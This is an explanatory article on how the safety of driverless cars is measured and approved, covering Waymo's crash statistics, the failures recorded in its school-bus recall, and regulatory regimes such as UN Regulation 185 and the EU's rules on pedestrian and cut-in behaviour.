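Measuring a death rate precisely takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. The 95% margin of error on a count of $N$ deaths is about $1.96/\sqrt{N}$ of the count, so an estimate within 20% needs 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the second quarter of 2026, and would need 43 years at that pace. Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone cannot do it before release.

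When Waymo's crash rate is compared with that of human drivers, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller set of miles, which is Waymo's. Waymo's miles are therefore not too few just because Americans drive trillions of miles a year, though this argument is commonly misread that way. Waymo shows this with an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, where the confidence interval barely changes whether the human benchmark comes from 100 million miles or from trillions. Large differences in crash rate also take far fewer miles to establish than small ones.

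The stronger version of the argument is that the mileage count should restart whenever the software changes. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions. The company replies that safety researchers often pool data from different versions and even different manufacturers, as in studies of automatic emergency braking, and that it tests each new release before using it.

The restart matters more for deaths than for injuries. At 17 million miles a month, a new version would have to run unchanged for 16 months to drive 275 million miles, so no version is likely to drive enough to prove its safety from deaths alone. But in a single month, the cars would be expected to have 64 injury crashes at the human benchmark rate and 11 at Waymo's average rate. If an update made the cars as dangerous as the average driver, the injury count would probably reveal it within weeks. It would not quickly reveal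 a fault that rarely causes a crash but is often fatal when it does.

### The crashes that remain

The table shows how the main types of injury crash have changed in Waymo's data.

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
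| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

About half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear, and other drivers cause most of those. Understanding AI reviewed the reports of 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those 48 the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

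The 48% reduction is close to the 50% expected for a fleet that never ran into the car in front but was hit from behind as often as everyone else. Every two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so the average driver is equally likely to be in either. Teoh and colleagues found much the same pattern. Waymo's rate of striking another car from behind was 91% lower than the human rate, and its rate of being struck was 40% lower, though with only 13 crashes the second difference could be due to chance.

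RSS likewise makes the rear driver responsible for keeping a safe distance. Waymo's record is best for the types of collision that an RSS-style guarantee covers and weakest for the type it excludes. The data don't show that any proof produced this result, but they do show that a car that is never to blame would still be involved in a substantial number of injuries. The 88 crashes outside the guarantee outnumber those of all the other types in the table combined.

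At intersections, the cars seem to do more than such a guarantee requires. If they avoided only the crashes they would have caused, the reduction should be around 50%. The 96% reduction suggests that they also avoid many crashes that other drivers would have caused.

The way a car drives can still make others more likely to hit it. Understanding AI describes two rear-end crashes in which Waymos may have braked for no reason, and other crashes after Waymos stopped in poor places. In one of these, in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car was not qualified for freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

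Waymo's comparison leaves out this crash because it happened on a freeway and because no other vehicle touched the Waymo. The company counts only crashes in which its car made contact, since police records do not list vehicles that made none. This rule treats Waymos and human-driven cars alike, but it excludes crashes caused by the main danger of passive safety, which is that a stationary car can make others crash into each other.

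### Other objections to the comparison

Many of Waymo's cars are empty when they crash, so there is nobody inside to injure. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 cars. Jang compared the share of crashes that cause injuries, rather than crash rates, and estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not a car has passengers. Its airbag crashes also fell by 82%, so empty seats cannot explain most of the reduction.

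Empty miles are a bigger problem for Waymo's claim that at least 841 people avoided injury. The figure assumes that people would otherwise have driven every mile the fleet drove. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. If half of all its miles were empty and private cars had made the same trips without the empty miles, human drivers would have been in about 512 injury crashes. The fleet was in 183, so it would have prevented about 330. Human ride-hailing drivers also cover empty miles, so the true number is probably between 330 and 841.

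Insurance data suggest that comparing Waymo with newer cars makes little difference to its results, although CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that they would look less impressive against new cars with modern driver assistance. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Against the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re produced these figures with Waymo, so an independent replication would be useful.

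Waymo's safety around cyclists is less certain than its table suggests. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Companies have to report even very minor contact with cyclists, which may have inflated the count. Waymo's later data cover far more miles and show 86% fewer injury crashes, but they also use Waymo's own corrections.

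Crash data don't include some harms, such as those to a patient whose ambulance is delayed. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

Waymo publishes the identifiers of its crash reports and its miles in each cell, so outsiders can check its work. In 2024, it began counting crashes with injuries of unknown severity after two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, contacted the company.

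### What is known about other operators

No such check is possible for the other American fleets now in service. From August 2025 to mid-March 2026, Understanding AI found five injury crashes for Amazon's Zoox, two for May Mobility and none for Tesla, counting those with a safety driver on board. These counts don't show which company is safest. At the human rate in Waymo's Austin benchmark, a fleet would have to drive about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it was better than the average driver. Tesla also removes the descriptions from its public crash reports, so outsiders can't tell what happened.

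Jang's method doesn't need mileage data, so it can include every company that files reports. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were the striking car about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Without the largest operator, the figure was 14, but with an interval from 0 to 45. Other companies' cars therefore also seem to hit the car in front less often than they are hit from behind. This ratio doesn't measure how often the cars crash, so a fleet could have a low ratio and still crash too often.

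The share of crashes that a company's driverless cars mainly caused is a poor measure of their overall safety, as the case of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, shows. Teoh and colleagues judged Cruise's driverless cars to be a likely or possible main cause in 22% of their reportable crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. Cruise had stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after another vehicle threw a woman into the path of one of its cars, which dragged her about 20 feet. Crash rates are a better measure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that Chen and Shladover (2024) compared these rates within San Francisco for driverless Cruise and Waymo cars, human-supervised automated cars, and Uber's ride-hailing service.

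In China, Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about crashes.

In early April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The Poisson calculation depends on the assumption that crashes happen independently, which is reasonable for human drivers because they don't all fail at the same time. A fleet that shares one control system can go many millions of miles with few crashes and then have several on the same day, so its past record may understate the risk.

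## What an approval covers today

Crash records accumulate only after a fleet is on the road, so anyone who approves a new driverless vehicle needs other evidence. In late 2026, that evidence is usually a safety case, backed by tests and a commitment to monitor the vehicle in service. None of the main approval schemes requires a guarantee against a stated policy set. The European Union comes closest, because its rules quantify some of the things that other road users may do.

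### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. Waymo's published approach works roughly like this:

1. The company claims that its driverless service in a particular area poses no unreasonable risk.
2. To argue for this, it looks for hazards in the vehicle's hardware, in the way it drives and in the running of the service. For each hazard it sets *acceptance criteria*, the results that it will count as good enough. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), these concern matters such as avoiding incidents, completing journeys and complying with driving rules.
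3. It gathers evidence. For collision avoidance, Kusano and colleagues describe how engineers assemble driving situations that suit the new area, run the candidate software through them in simulation, and estimate collisions and serious injuries. They also check how the area differs from earlier ones and which situations they had to add.
4. The evidence supports the claim only under certain assumptions. The simulator has to be realistic, the situations have to resemble those on the area's streets, and NIEON, the simulated attentive driver, has to be a fair benchmark.
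5. After release, the company monitors whether the cars perform as well as its reviewers expected when they approved the launch, as *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains. Until then, Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predictions.

Waymo also assesses whether the case as a whole is credible, for example whether each criterion is reasonable. But it judges its own case, and no federal agency has to accept the result before the cars drive.

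Two standards shape many of these documents. The American safety organisation UL first published one of them, UL 4600, in 2020, and Koopman led the writing. It lists what a safety case for an autonomous product must address and calls for an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for driving, so two companies can both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The delivery robot in Tallinn may be an example, since its operator blamed lighting and the alignment of the signals rather than a failed part. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a brake controller that stops working. Under ISO 21448, developers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They address known hazards by changing the design or restricting the operating domain, and they search for unknown ones by testing.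 Developers can't list the hazards they haven't found, so they have to argue that those are rare enough.

A safety case can contain a proof, such as the RSS proof about following distance, but it doesn't have to. Waymo's collision tests cover a large sample of situations instead.

Monitoring is also difficult because serious crashes are rare, so researchers look for *leading indicators*, signs of risk that appear more often than crashes do. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study that tested two of them on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These indicators are useful for rear-end crashes, but neither would flag a car that drives past a stopped school bus on an otherwise empty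 road.

### Who approves the car

The table compares six routes to the road.

| Route | Who decides | Main evidence | Behaviour by others listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | National approval authority | Audited safety management, safety case, tests, monitoring | In general terms, without limits |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | National approval authority | Safety concept, audit, tests, monitoring | Yes, with numbers for some situations |
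| Britain's 2024 Act | Transport secretary | Evidence that the vehicle drives safely and legally | Not in the Act |
| US federal law | The manufacturer | Self-certification, then crash reports | No |
| California | Two state agencies | Permit applications, then reports | No |
| China | Government authorities | Detailed national standards, still in draft in June 2026 | Not settled in June 2026 |

The UN rules are the newest. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that they require audited safety management over the system's whole life, credible test environments, and a device that records safety data. They come in two legal forms. Under Global Technical Regulation No. 26, each country decides how to put the rules into national law. Regulation 185 belongs to a treaty under which countries recognise each other's approvals, and it is not yet in force.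 According to a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, it will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (March 2026), the law firm Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft global regulation. The draft's central rule is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

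This is a safety property based on blame, so it depends on what "cause" means. In May the engineering association SAE proposed a partial answer, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. If a car crashed during the maker's road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests, the maker would have to find the root cause. If the system played a part, the maker would also have to show how it had dealt with the problem before getting approval. That may be hard for end-to-end systems, in which one neural network does all the driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has raised this problem with the UN group and proposed that special requirements be considered for such systems.

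Assessors are still working out how to apply Regulation 185. In a paper dated 30 September 2026, Britain pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching provision for assessing them. The official guidance is unfinished, with a vote expected in March.

The United States helped write the global regulation but doesn't have to adopt it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that decides it cannot incorporate the text must notify the UN of the reason. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and Sidley notes that no federal regulation covers automated driving itself. A company can therefore certify a vehicle's brakes and seat belts without federal approval of its automated driving system.

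Federal oversight then works mainly through crash reports, investigations and recalls. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the states' separate rules with a clearer federal framework. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with planned chapters on safety cases and remote assistance, and is taking comments until July 2027.

California requires companies to get a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles before testing or deploying driverless cars, and its Public Utilities Commission decides who may carry passengers. A permit limits the company to a described operating domain, but it doesn't establish that the car is safe around a specified set of pedestrians and drivers.

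Britain's Act makes the transport secretary responsible for authorising vehicles and issuing the statement of safety principles. The statement's "careful and competent" standard does not specify what other people might do. China seems to be moving towards more detailed rules. In June its industry ministry was preparing mandatory standards that build on the global regulation with more specific technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

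### The behaviours Europe lists

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. It contains something close to a policy set:

- The vehicle ahead may brake as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in.
- A pedestrian in plain view may cross at up to 5 km/h, and a cyclist at up to 15 km/h. The automated vehicle must avoid them at any speed up to 60 km/h.
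- If something hides the pedestrian or cyclist, the vehicle need not avoid the collision, but it must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.
- Another vehicle may cut in, as long as it was visible for 0.72 seconds beforehand and leaves enough time.

For a cut-in, the time to collision when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into the lane must be more than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

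Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ is the automated vehicle's maximum deceleration, $\rho$ is its response time of 0.1 seconds, and $\tau$ is the time its brakes take to build up. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² must avoid the collision if the cut-in leaves it at least 1.64 seconds. For a bus with standing passengers, the maker may assume braking of only 2.4 m/s², which raises the limit to 3.63 seconds. Softer braking is easier on passengers like those who fell in Tallinn, but it also means the bus is required to avoid a collision in fewer of the cut-ins that other drivers might make.

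The pedestrian limit fits the car in town well. Someone standing 2 metres from the car's path who sets off at 5 km/h (1.39 m/s) reaches the path after 1.44 seconds. At 13 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², the car needs 18.6 metres to stop. Without braking, it covers that distance in 1.43 seconds. If the car is more than 18.6 metres away when she sets off, it can stop short of her. If it is nearer, it can keep going and its front will pass just before she arrives.

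This leaves almost no margin, and it fails for anyone faster. A person running at 3 m/s arrives after 0.67 seconds, when the car has gone 8.7 metres. If she sets off when the car is between 8.7 and 18.6 metres away, the car can neither stop before it reaches her nor pass before she arrives, so she is safe only if she gets across in time. Even 1.6 m/s, the walking speed used in machinery standards, is above the European limit. For pedestrians above that limit, the regulation lets the vehicle switch from avoiding a collision to reducing its severity, if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer.

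The rule for hidden pedestrians is weaker still. It requires a car to slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact, so a car travelling at 13 m/s (47 km/h) can hit a child at 27 km/h and still comply. The rule is more demanding at lower speeds. In Santa Monica, where European law doesn't apply, the Waymo slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl. To meet the European rule, it would have had to hit her at less than 4.6 mph, and Waymo's figure is too imprecise to show whether it did.

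These limits are not proven guarantees. Approval authorities check the manufacturer's safety argument through "targeted spot checks and tests". A manufacturer may use other values if it documents its assumptions and supports them with data from vehicles in service. Approval means the authority considers the remaining risk acceptable for the vehicle's entry into service. The manufacturer stays responsible for safety afterwards.

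The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service. Its suggested limit, given in a footnote, is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about three times that at an average speed of 30 mph. To demonstrate the limit from road data with 95% confidence, a fleet would need 30 million hours without a death, which would take 1,500 vehicles five and a half years at 10 hours a day each. The original scheme allowed at most 1,500 vehicles of one type to be registered in a year, so nobody could have shown this before approval. The figure can serve as a target for a safety case, but most of the evidence for meeting it has to come from simulation and argument.

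In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the 1,500 limit for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. These cars must avoid all collisions with road users who cut in, cross or stand in the way, however fast those people move. No moving car could meet this requirement if it were taken literally. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs almost 8 metres to stop, based on the earlier regulation's response and braking figures for cars, and someone could step out 1 metre ahead. The manufacturer must choose a lower maximum speed where the car park calls for it. The approval authority sets the pass marks for the tests, and those tests therefore determine which pedestrians the requirement covers in practice.

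### Waymo's school-bus recall

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses with flashing red lights. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company found a software problem that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on too soon.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* dates the affected software to a release on 20 August 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after media reports of the violations. Waymo issued a corrected version on 5 November, had updated its cars by 17 November, and believed they now handled school buses better than human drivers. On 10 December it notified NHTSA of a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles, according to NTSB.

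The Austin school district disagreed that the problem was solved. In a letter published by NHTSA, it counted five violations after Waymo said on 5 November that the updates were in place. In one, a car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when students travel.

Some of those five violations may have happened before every car had the new software, but that can't explain the incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, both of which NTSB is investigating. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reported that the district had counted 24 violations by the middle of that month. The district again asked for a halt during school hours. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, wrote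 that schools in Atlanta had reported another six.

It is still unclear whether the fix was adequate. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing the recall that Claims Journal also covered. It involves 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally, which could also be used to check the comparison with human drivers.

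The episode shows a gap in the evidence Waymo has published. Its collision-avoidance tests start from a conflict with another road user, so a car that passes a bus when no child is nearby has nothing to avoid and can't fail them. Compliance with driving rules is a separate part of the safety case, but whatever tests the company used for that part did not keep the August release off the road, and the tests of the corrected version did not prevent the January violations. A proof of legal safety would include "stop and remain stopped while the lights flash" as a formula to check, though the car would still have to recognise the lights.

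### A model certificate

A short certificate could show the public what an approval covers. The example below, for the car that passes a busy pavement at 13 m/s, combines Koschi and Althoff's traffic-rule assumptions with an RSS limit on the car ahead. The numbers are illustrative, and the last column marks what current approvals omit.

| Line | Model certificate | In current approvals |
|---|---|---|
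| Safety property | The car comes to rest before it touches any person or vehicle whose behaviour is covered | Stated, but the meaning of "cause a collision" is unsettled |
| Behaviour covered | People without priority stay on the pavement. People at a crossing may step out at any moment. The car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s² | Partly filled in by the EU; **blank** elsewhere |
| Behaviour excluded | Everything else, including running into the road, driving into the car's lane without priority and hitting the car from behind | **Blank**; the EU's limits only imply it |
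| Sensing | The car detects everyone within 20 metres ahead, with errors of at most 0.2 metres in position and 0.1 m/s in speed, and brakes within 0.5 seconds | Duty to detect; **blank** for range, errors and missed people |
| Operating domain | Dry streets in daylight, with no parked vehicles hiding the pavement and no school opening or closing | Filled in by the manufacturer |
| Residual risk | At most one collision with a pedestrian per million hours, including people the sensors miss | Suggested figure for deaths in the EU; **blank** elsewhere |
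| Withdrawal | A collision with someone whose behaviour was covered, a collision rate above the limit, a traffic violation that recurs after a fix, or new software without a new assessment | Reporting duties; **blank** for the level that ends approval |

People who live on the street would probably learn most from the exclusions. For example, the certificate doesn't cover a child who runs off the pavement 12 metres ahead. Residents might still accept it, since human drivers can't promise better, or they might ask for a lower speed. At present they can't easily debate this, because nobody has to tell them which behaviour the car's safety depends on.

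Any human behaviour that is not on the certificate's covered list counts as excluded, so the list works even if, as manufacturers could object, it will never be complete. The harder objection is that fixed numbers could freeze a technology that is still changing. That is a good reason to let manufacturers propose their own values, as the EU does, but the certificate should still include those values.

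The line on residual risk sets a limit on collisions rather than deaths because regulators can check a collision limit sooner. If 1,500 cars drove 10 hours a day for 200 days without hitting a pedestrian, that would support the limit with 95% confidence. A fleet that failed the test would do so early, after perhaps a handful of collisions, while the approval authority could still restrict it to streets where fewer people step into the road.
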